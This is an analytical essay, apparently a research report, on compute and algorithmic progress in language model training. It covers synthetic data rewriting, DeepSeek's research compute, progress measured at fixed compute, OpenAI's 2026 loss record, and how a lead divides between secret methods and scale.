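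Part of the reason is the compute that rewriting takes. Producing one rewritten token takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriting model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Training on that token takes six per parameter of the new model. A model suited to a budget of $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP has around 160 million parameters, so rewriting a token takes about seven times as much compute as training on it. For the 22-billion-parameter model in the largest run, rewriting takes about 5 per cent as much compute as training. A researcher who tried rewriting only in a small run, and counted all the compute it used, would have found it nearly useless.

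But small runs of increasing size did predict the right choice. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and used it to choose the share for a run 33 times larger. The loss came within 1.1 per cent of the forecast, and the chosen share beat the three others they tried (none, half and all). The new model also predicted text better than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute.

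The best share of rewritten text depends on the task. For mathematics and code, it rose to 100 per cent within the small runs, probably because the rewriting model had learned from better mathematics and code than the natural corpus contained. If so, part of the gain is a form of distillation. The compute estimate leaves out the $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to train the rewriting model.

Frontier developers have no stronger model to rewrite their data, so the researchers also tested rewriting without one. They trained a rewriting model on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, this beat the best run on the original text alone, where results began to get worse after three passes over the data.

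Qin and colleagues are less optimistic. In their experiments, paraphrased text helped more than repetition only in small models or when text was very scarce, and their law predicts that paraphrasing is ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more if there are at least 80 fresh tokens per parameter. They used the same 1.7-billion-parameter rewriting model throughout and tested paraphrasing as an alternative to repetition. Roberts and colleagues combined the two and, in the test with scarce text, used larger rewriting models for larger new models. Their largest model in that test also had fewer than two fresh tokens per parameter, and extra text of any kind helps most when fresh text is that scarce. Neither group has tested rewriting with scarce text above 3 billion parameters.

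## How much research compute stood behind DeepSeek's efficient models

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of a near-frontier model that took little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues cite the contrast as evidence that hardware limits would not stop progress.

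The 2.788 million GPU hours cover only the official training run and exclude the research that produced the methods. DeepSeek gives no figure for the compute used in that research, but the sizes of its published tests set a minimum, and what outsiders know about its chips gives a rough idea of the rest.

### What the 2.788 million hours cover

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The post-training figure is about two and a half hours on the 2,048-chip cluster, which is almost certainly too little to include training the internal reasoning model that wrote many of V3's practice examples.

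The hours are plausible for a model of this kind. V3 has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That works out to $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for each chip over the pretraining hours, which is an ordinary speed. The general cost formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours. Other developers have since reported similar figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

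Llama took 11 times as many hours as V3 and uses 11 times as many parameters for each token. Since Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours. Llama's base model predicts held-out text slightly better than V3's (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548), but V3's is well ahead in mathematics (61.6 against 49.0 on one benchmark) and programming (65.2 against 54.9). DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, so part of that lead may come from the data.

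### Where DeepSeek tested its methods

**Fine-grained experts.** DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts combines many small experts with a few shared ones, which process every token. The shared experts learn what all tokens need, so the others can specialise. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) first tested the design in models with 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active, trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper lists 4.3 trillion operations per 2,048 tokens, so one run took about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is 170 GPU-hours at V3's chip speed, or $340 at $2 an hour.

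The new design reached the same loss as an older mixture-of-experts design that used 35 per cent more compute. In models with about 13 billion parameters, it clearly beat a version of the older design with experts 1.5 times as large. The advantage therefore already appeared to grow with size in small runs. The seven models in the main comparisons took about $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in total, and one large dense baseline accounts for half of that.

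The team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and a 145-billion-parameter model on 245 billion tokens, using about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for each. The smaller model roughly matched a dense model that used 2.5 times as much compute, and the larger one roughly matched a dense model that used 3.5 times as much. The second comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the dense model has 67 billion parameters and had seen fewer than four tokens per parameter at that point, against the usual 20. Both mixture-of-experts models also did worse than the dense ones on MMLU, which the team blamed on their small number of attention parameters.

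**Load balancing.** A router tends to overuse a few experts and leave others idle. The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, which slightly harms the model. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek repeated the comparison at 16 billion and 229 billion parameters before using the method in V3. The method improved loss at every size, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

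**Latent attention.** When a Transformer writes text, it keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. With V3's 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token per layer. Latent attention stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 numbers for the token's position. This takes 57 times less memory. DeepSeek had tried multi-query attention, a simpler way to save memory, in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, but that model did poorly on multiple-choice tests.

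The saving matters mostly when people use the model, so it hardly changes the training FLOP count. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, which has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. V2 trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, using about $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest test of latent attention before V3 was therefore a complete model trained with nearly a third of V3's compute.

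**Multi-token prediction.** During training, a small extra module predicts the token after the next one, so the model gets more feedback from each position. DeepSeek adapted this idea from published work by other researchers, changing how the predictions depend on one another. In comparisons at two model sizes, adding the module barely changed the loss on held-out text but raised most benchmark scores. With the module, the larger model solved 53.7 per cent of programming problems, up from 44.5 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by about a point.

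**Low-precision training.** V3 does most of its multiplications with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so a single extreme value can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In tests at two model sizes, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. With a simpler grouping, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of around 300 billion tokens. That run took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of the compute for V3's pretraining, so a fairly small experiment could reveal the problem.

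For each method except latent attention, the table gives the compute for one run at the smallest and largest model sizes that DeepSeek described. The estimates use six operations per active parameter per token, except for fine-grained experts, where Dai and colleagues list the operations.

| Method | Smallest model tested | Compute (FLOP) | Largest model tested | Compute (FLOP) | Largest test as a share of V3's pretraining |
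|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | 2 billion parameters | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 145 billion | $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.1% |
| Load balancing | 1 billion | Under $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 229 billion | $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.2% |
| Multi-token prediction | 16 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 229 billion | $6.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.1% |
| Low-precision training | 16 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 230 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.4% |

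### What the published tests add up to

V3's developers compared a baseline with a changed model at two sizes for each of three methods: load balancing, multi-token prediction and low-precision training. The six runs at the smaller size took about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The six at the larger size took

$$2 \times (7.2 + 6.8 + 11.3) \times 10^{22} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Together they come to a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, or less if several comparisons shared one baseline. At V3's chip speed, that is about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1 million at the same rental price.

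This is a minimum, because DeepSeek described almost only changes that it kept, apart from the 8-bit run that diverged. It gave no account of tuning, other failed ideas or experiments on training text, though it had also revised that text since V2. Barnett's catalogue, which includes five DeepSeek methods from 2024, also depends on what the company chose to publish.

Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax suggest a larger total. If DeepSeek's other research and development compute also cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as its final run, V3's $5.6 million run would imply another $19 million to $52 million, or 9.5 million to 26 million GPU-hours. The three companies differ a lot, and DeepSeek may differ from all of them, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

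### What is known about the company's chips

According to its papers, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and ran the DeepSeekMoE experiments on clusters of H800s and older A100s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips than the H100, to comply with American export rules. V3's report does not include the company's total number of chips.

In the best-known outside estimate, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It estimated that these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that DeepSeek had ordered many H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China. SemiAnalysis also reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and not all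 of the chips are available for research because DeepSeek also has to serve its users.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company with 50,000 chips could still feel short of them compared with its American rivals, so the remark does not settle how many DeepSeek had. Sanderson and colleagues also note that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to doubt the hours for the final run.

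DeepSeek did not need the disputed 50,000 chips to have a research budget in the usual proportion to V3's final run. That run took 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which provides about 18 million GPU-hours a year. The same cluster could have supplied the 9.5 million to 26 million GPU-hours of other research in about 6 to 18 months. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips and used them all for research, it could have spent more than a hundred times V3's compute on experiments in one year.

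### Newer ideas, up to DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation, which has two models. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, using about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, using about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. DeepSeek still found that Flash's base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Flash also trained on twice as much text, from a newer corpus, so the improvement can't be attributed to its architecture alone.

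Two of V4's new features started in much smaller models. One is sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier text. DeepSeek tested an early form in *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), on a model with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 270 billion tokens. That took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or a two-thousandth of V4-Pro's compute. Sanderson and colleagues cite speed-ups of 9 times for processing text and 6 times for computing the corrections to the model's parameters.

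DeepSeek then put a different version into V3.2, a full-size model, and developed it further for V4. Some of V4's layers compress every four tokens into one stored entry and use only the most relevant entries, while others compress every 128 tokens into one. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations to write each new token, and 10 per cent of its memory for keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from September, describes further compression of this memory.

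The other feature is constrained hyper-connections. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections, which other researchers had proposed, split this signal into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in networks with many such layers. For example, if each of V4-Pro's 61 layers amplified the signal by 10 per cent, it would grow more than 300-fold over the whole network.

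*mHC* (2025) solves this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and each of their rows and columns to add up to 1. The mixing step can then average the streams but not amplify them. DeepSeek tested the constrained form in models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In V4, DeepSeek uses four streams, which add 6.7 per cent to the time of a training step. A researcher who tried plain hyper-connections only in a shallow network could have missed the instability, but the remedy did not require a frontier run.

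Other faults appeared in V4's large-scale training. V3 had trained without ever returning to an earlier checkpoint, but V4's loss jumped repeatedly, and the jumps came back even after DeepSeek returned to a checkpoint. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. It used two remedies. One, switched on only after a jump, chooses each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The other limits the size of certain numbers inside the experts. DeepSeek does not fully understand why either works. The company had years of experience with these designs and had already trained V3, so the episode is good evidence that some problems don't show up in smaller tests. Moonshot had similar trouble with Muon in Kimi K2.

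### A small budget or a large research fleet

DeepSeek clearly designed some of its methods around its hardware. The H800's slow links would have left V3's chips waiting for data, because the experts for one token sit on many different chips. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, limited each token to experts on at most four eight-chip machines, and had chips calculate while data travels. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to use these methods.

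This supports the claim that scarcity shaped the engineering, but it is weaker evidence that scarcity produced the main savings. Any developer would want a model that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion. Many other companies were short of chips and did not develop latent attention. DeepSeek's success alone cannot show whether a tight budget helps or hinders, because nobody knows what the company would have found with ten times the compute.

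The case that DeepSeek needed a large research fleet is strongest for confirming that new methods work at scale. A university could have run DeepSeek's first tests of fine-grained experts, but the larger tests used 1 to 3 per cent of V3's compute. A single run with 8-bit numbers at the larger size would cost about $180,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, and the comparison needs two runs. DeepSeek could also try latent attention and fine-grained experts together in a complete earlier model, V2. A laboratory without a cluster of a thousand or more chips could have had the same ideas but could not have tested them in this way.

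The main unknown in DeepSeek's research compute is how many ideas failed. Suppose DeepSeek tried 100 changes, each in a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. Each run would take about 15,500 GPU-hours, so all 100 would take about 1.6 million, which is about a month on the V3 cluster and less than V3's final run. Repeating all 100 tests at the larger size would take between 5.5 million and 9 million GPU-hours, two to three times the final run, which is still possible with a few thousand chips.

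## How much progress remains when training compute is held constant

Several of DeepSeek's savings came from methods that help more in larger runs, so a laboratory that trains only small models could copy them all and save much less. Part of the gain in published yearly rates of algorithmic progress also came from larger runs, because the rates cover years in which training runs grew about fourfold annually.

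If every run had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, pretraining efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain would have come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Comparisons between much larger models suggest faster progress, but they also include gains from better training text and post-training, and developers rarely publish the compute figures outsiders need to check them.

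### One series of models, several rates

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year. The gain over a dense Transformer would stay at 2, the value the researchers assume for mixture of experts.

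The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their slopes differ. To match a Transformer trained with $T$ FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $T^{0.093/0.067}$, or $T^{1.39}$, so the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute grows as $T^{0.39}$. When $T$ grows by a factor of 4.1, the ratio grows by a factor of $4.1^{0.39}$, or about 1.7, which is slightly more than the published rate.

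A Transformer that splits its compute between parameters and data by Kaplan's 2020 rule gives different rates of progress at different sizes. The MIT group's formula gives a gain from the Chinchilla rule of 3.7 for a new model trained with $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and 7.3 for one trained with $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP about a year later in the hypothetical series.

| Reference method | Yearly growth in the measured gain |
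|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Transformer under the 2020 rule, $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP | Close to zero |
| Transformer under the 2020 rule, around $10^{22}$ FLOP | About 100% |
| Dense Transformer under the Chinchilla rule | Zero |

The zero in the last row depends on assuming that mixture of experts always gives a factor of 2. If its advantage grows with compute, as Krajewski's and Tian's groups estimated, the measured gain would rise by about 9 to 15 per cent a year, again without any new method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress measured from a fixed starting point can stay rapid even when nothing improves on the methods already in use.

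### Fixing compute at one level

Forethought used the first version of the MIT paper to compare efficiency gains under growing and fixed training compute. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, which implies a doubling time close to the 8 months reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold over the same period.

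The switch to the Transformer accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. According to the MIT group's fitted lines, a Transformer trained with $10^{18}$ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 90 times as much. All other changes over the eight years combined account for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

| What the estimate counts | Gain, 2017–2025 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
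| All changes, compute growing as it did | 21,400 | 3.5 | 7 months |
| All changes, compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 155 | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Same, without the switch to the Transformer | About 1.7 | 1.07 | About 10 years |

The last row is a rough estimate because small rounding errors in the exponents can change the 90 by a factor of two. If the true figure were 45, the other changes would have added about 17 per cent a year instead of 7.

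The result also depends on the choice of $10^{18}$ FLOP. The same fitted lines give the effect of the switch at other amounts of training compute, and the last column spreads that one-time effect evenly over eight years.

| Compute of the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Apparent yearly gain over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 15 | 1.4 |
| $10^{18}$ | 90 | 1.8 |
| $10^{20}$ | 540 | 2.2 |
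| $10^{22}$ | 3,200 | 2.7 |

The two larger sizes are far larger than the runs in the experiments. At the small end, $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they count would give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

These calculations hold the training text fixed. Patel and Han trained only Transformers, using $10^{19}$ FLOP per run, and found gains from text and recipes that together come to about 1.9-fold a year. Progress in small runs since 2019 has therefore been much faster than the bottom row of the first table suggests, though the gain from filtering text may shrink in larger runs.

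### Comparing each year's methods with the last

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that developers compare their new models with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier, not with LSTMs. That would remove most of the distortion.

Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods seem to give a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

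The size of the distortion depends on how fast the gain grows with compute. If the advantage of new methods over old ones rises as $C^{\gamma}$, a threefold increase in compute inflates the measured gain by a factor of $3^{\gamma}$. The inflation is 12 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.1, about what Tian's group found for mixture of experts, and 53 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.39, the value for Transformers against LSTMs. It compounds if the reference never changes, so compute growing 4.1-fold a year for eight years would inflate the Transformer's gain over the LSTM about 80-fold.

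Davidson wants to judge whether AI systems that do research could set off rapid progress without more hardware. In economists' models, the answer depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If this ratio is high enough, each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Counting gains that came from larger training runs as algorithmic progress overstates the ratio. Davidson expects the correction to be small but has no company data to test this, and asks AI companies to publish the necessary measurements.

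Year-by-year comparison also understates what some methods contributed in the past. If a method helped little when a laboratory adopted it but greatly once training runs had grown a thousandfold, almost none of its benefit appears in any year's figure. That is appropriate for estimating progress under constant compute, but it would leave out much of what the Transformer contributed to models as compute actually grew.

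### Better models from similar compute

Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, neither of which is an LSTM. Both models were trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on MMLU. Epoch AI's range of two- to fivefold a year implies a total gain of roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over the five years between them.

Known methods can account for a gain of that size. At GPT-3's compute, the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 3 over the split between parameters and data that OpenAI used. Tian estimates a gain of about 7 from mixture of experts at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and Patel and Han measured a gain of 12 from better text. Together these multiply to about 250. This is a rough figure, because the estimates come from different scales and tests, and separate gains rarely multiply in full.

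The gain from new methods also depends on the level at which compute is held constant. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of only a factor of 1.1, and mixture of experts a factor of 2.9. A developer who stays at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP therefore gains much more from recent inventions than one who stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

Post-training and the choice of test complicate the comparison. GPT-3 had no reinforcement learning, and developers have since learned to write training text that resembles multiple-choice questions. By 2025 OpenAI had much stronger models that could write or select training examples for a small one. If OpenAI used them this way, the small model's training compute would understate the compute needed to produce it.

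Small training runs have also improved recently without more compute. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the nanoGPT speed-run record fell from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup on unchanged hardware. But the contest began from an ordinary GPT-2 set-up, and its entrants tuned everything to one loss on one dataset, so the pace is weak evidence about models of other sizes.

According to Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 Claude models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, including post-training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply on the same page notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

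Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes these modest totals to fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of at most $10^{26}$ FLOP. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A laboratory can therefore hold the size of its final runs constant while its total compute keeps growing, so Anthropic's case is evidence only about limits on final runs.

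### OpenAI's loss record

The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 covers 13 base models, meaning models before post-training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that advances in AI come mainly from training better predictors of text and that developers should compare their progress by perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 lists several later values, with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

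| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Cotra and Denain excluded it when they calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. 机器之心 gives a range of 4 to 10 for that ratio.

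The flat stretch before 2026 is as hard to explain as the fall after it. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If better methods had tripled effective compute each year, as the 2024 estimate suggests, they alone would have raised it about 20-fold. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, that increase should have reduced the excess loss by about a quarter.

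OpenAI may have used its better methods to train base models with less compute instead of training better ones. A model that matches GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, but the chart shows it as no progress. Alternatively, the methods may have improved slowly, or the measurement may not capture the improvement.

Mowshowitz suggests that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 11 per cent higher. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 1.01 with the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges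 that its set of held-out code is small.

The index scores in the table show how much progress the loss record misses. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, while the index rose 22 points. Cunningham and colleagues counted each point as 15 per cent more effective compute, which makes the rise equivalent to about 20 times the compute. Reinforcement learning produced much of this gain but used additional compute, so the gain does not count as progress at constant compute.

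### What the fall in loss is worth

Converting OpenAI's fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing the irreducible loss of its test code, which nobody outside the company can estimate. The next table shows how much the result depends on that value, for a fall from about 0.90 (roughly the level before 2026) to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 and an assumed scaling exponent of 0.10.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Excess loss before | Excess loss after | Compute the old recipe would need |
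|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.761 | 5 times as much |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.461 | 14 times as much |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.161 | 500 times as much |

A training run five times larger could explain the whole fall in loss if none of the loss is irreducible. If the irreducible loss is 0.3, OpenAI would have needed a threefold gain from methods or data on top of the larger run. An irreducible loss of 0.6 would imply an extraordinary advance. The scaling exponent for this text is also unknown, and a lower one would raise the gain required in all three cases.

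The commentator gw thinks compute is the most likely explanation, and that OpenAI had accumulated unused chips and two years of ordinary research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a base model from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. The base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed five to six months later, gw estimates. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so the timing fits gw's explanation, with room for one or two further increases in size.

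OpenAI's account gives more weight to new ideas. Pachocki expects that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's coding agent Codex contributed to some of the company's pretraining insights. That would be evidence that methods improved faster, but no one has published how large the contribution was.

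Better or more suitable training text could also be responsible. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include, which could lower loss on code without changing compute or architecture.

Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on whether progress sped up across the industry. Its scale differs from OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable. According to the values in 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.225 in an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Seven months is a short period, but a doubling is much smaller than a sevenfold acceleration, which makes an explanation specific to OpenAI more likely.

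Measures of finished models also did not accelerate as sharply as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, so two models with different losses may end up closer in capability once both can write out long reasoning.

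Separating the effects of compute, methods and data would require OpenAI to publish the FLOP used to reach each loss, as Raschka wants, and ideally the loss on several kinds of text. Training the 2026 recipe at the compute of a 2025 model would measure the gain at constant compute, and repeating the run with different training text would isolate the effect of data. OpenAI could probably do both with runs much smaller than its largest.

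### Whether past rates predict future ones

Even a perfect measurement of past progress at constant compute might predict future progress poorly. Forethought contrasts two pictures of how researchers find new methods. In one, methods work equally well at every scale, so researchers draw from a single pool that larger runs do not change. In the other, most important methods depend on scale, so each increase in compute opens a new pool, which researchers gradually exhaust.

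The slower fixed-compute rate is a reason to expect less progress once compute stops growing. The 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic, because a switch as valuable as the one from LSTMs to Transformers may not happen again. But past rates are a weaker guide if different levels of compute favor different methods. Research at $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many methods that would have been useless or gone unnoticed at $10^{27}$, and progress with compute fixed at $10^{32}$ FLOP could then be faster than any fixed-compute rate so far.

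Forethought supports this possibility by analogy, arguing that good organisation probably helps a group of 10,000 people more than a group of ten. The analogy is suggestive at most, since nobody knows how many new methods will become useful at the next levels of compute. Only a few scale-dependent changes since 2017 are well supported, too few to show whether such changes become more or less common as training runs grow.

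Larger runs could also make existing opportunities easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world that discovered the Transformer only in 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would see the advantage immediately. With small runs, they would have to separate a modest gain from the effects of poor tuning.

Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match one that used about 240 times as much compute with the methods available when the limit began. With a 13-month doubling time, the factor would be about 25, and the case for restricting research as well as compute would be weaker.

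However, that calculation uses a rate measured at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the gains at $10^{24}$ could be larger. backslashN infers from the compute totals of recent Claude models that agreements based on monitoring large clusters may already miss dangerous capabilities. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with runs of no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, capping the size of each run would constrain that developer much less than capping its research compute.

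## Whether a lead can be divided between secret methods and scale

A company can be ahead because it knows methods that its rivals don't, or because it trains larger models. This matters to governments because better security protects methods, while export controls limit compute. But if the secret methods are scale-dependent, part of the lead exists only because the company has both, and that part can't be assigned to either one.

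### A case with two laboratories

Suppose laboratory A trains a Transformer with $10^{22}$ FLOP, while laboratory B knows only the LSTM and has $10^{21}$ FLOP. The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give the compute $X$ an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with $T$ FLOP:

$$X(T) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} T^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\;T^{1.388}$$

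A's model matches an LSTM trained with about $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Measured in old-method compute, A therefore leads B about 32,000-fold.

B can catch up in two steps. If B learns the method first, its Transformer trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{24}$, so the method is worth a factor of 1,300. The tenfold increase in compute is then worth a factor of $10^{1.388}$, or about 24. If B gets the compute first, it trains a larger LSTM, so the compute is worth a factor of exactly 10, and learning the method is then worth 3,200. The total is a factor of 32,000 in either order.

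The method alone gives B a factor of 1,300 and the compute alone gives 10, which together make 13,000. The remaining factor of about 2.4 appears only when B has both. In this sense the two are complements, because each is worth more to a laboratory that has more of the other. (This is a looser meaning than the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimated.)

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the sizes the experiments covered. The factors could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but the dependence on order remains as long as the two slopes differ.

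The table repeats the calculation for other cases. In each pair of factors, the method's value comes first.

| A's secret | B's compute (FLOP) | A's lead | B gets the method first | B gets the compute first | Method's share, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | $10^{21}$ | 32,000 | 1,300 × 24 | 3,200 × 10 | 69% or 78% |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | $10^{19}$ | 3.2 million | 220 × 14,600 | 3,200 × 1,000 | 36% or 54% |
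| Modern instead of 2017-style Transformer | $10^{21}$ | 200 | 1.8 × 11 | 2.0 × 10 | 11% or 13% |
| Invented method with a gain of 5 at every size | $10^{21}$ | 50 | 5 × 10 | 5 × 10 | 41% |

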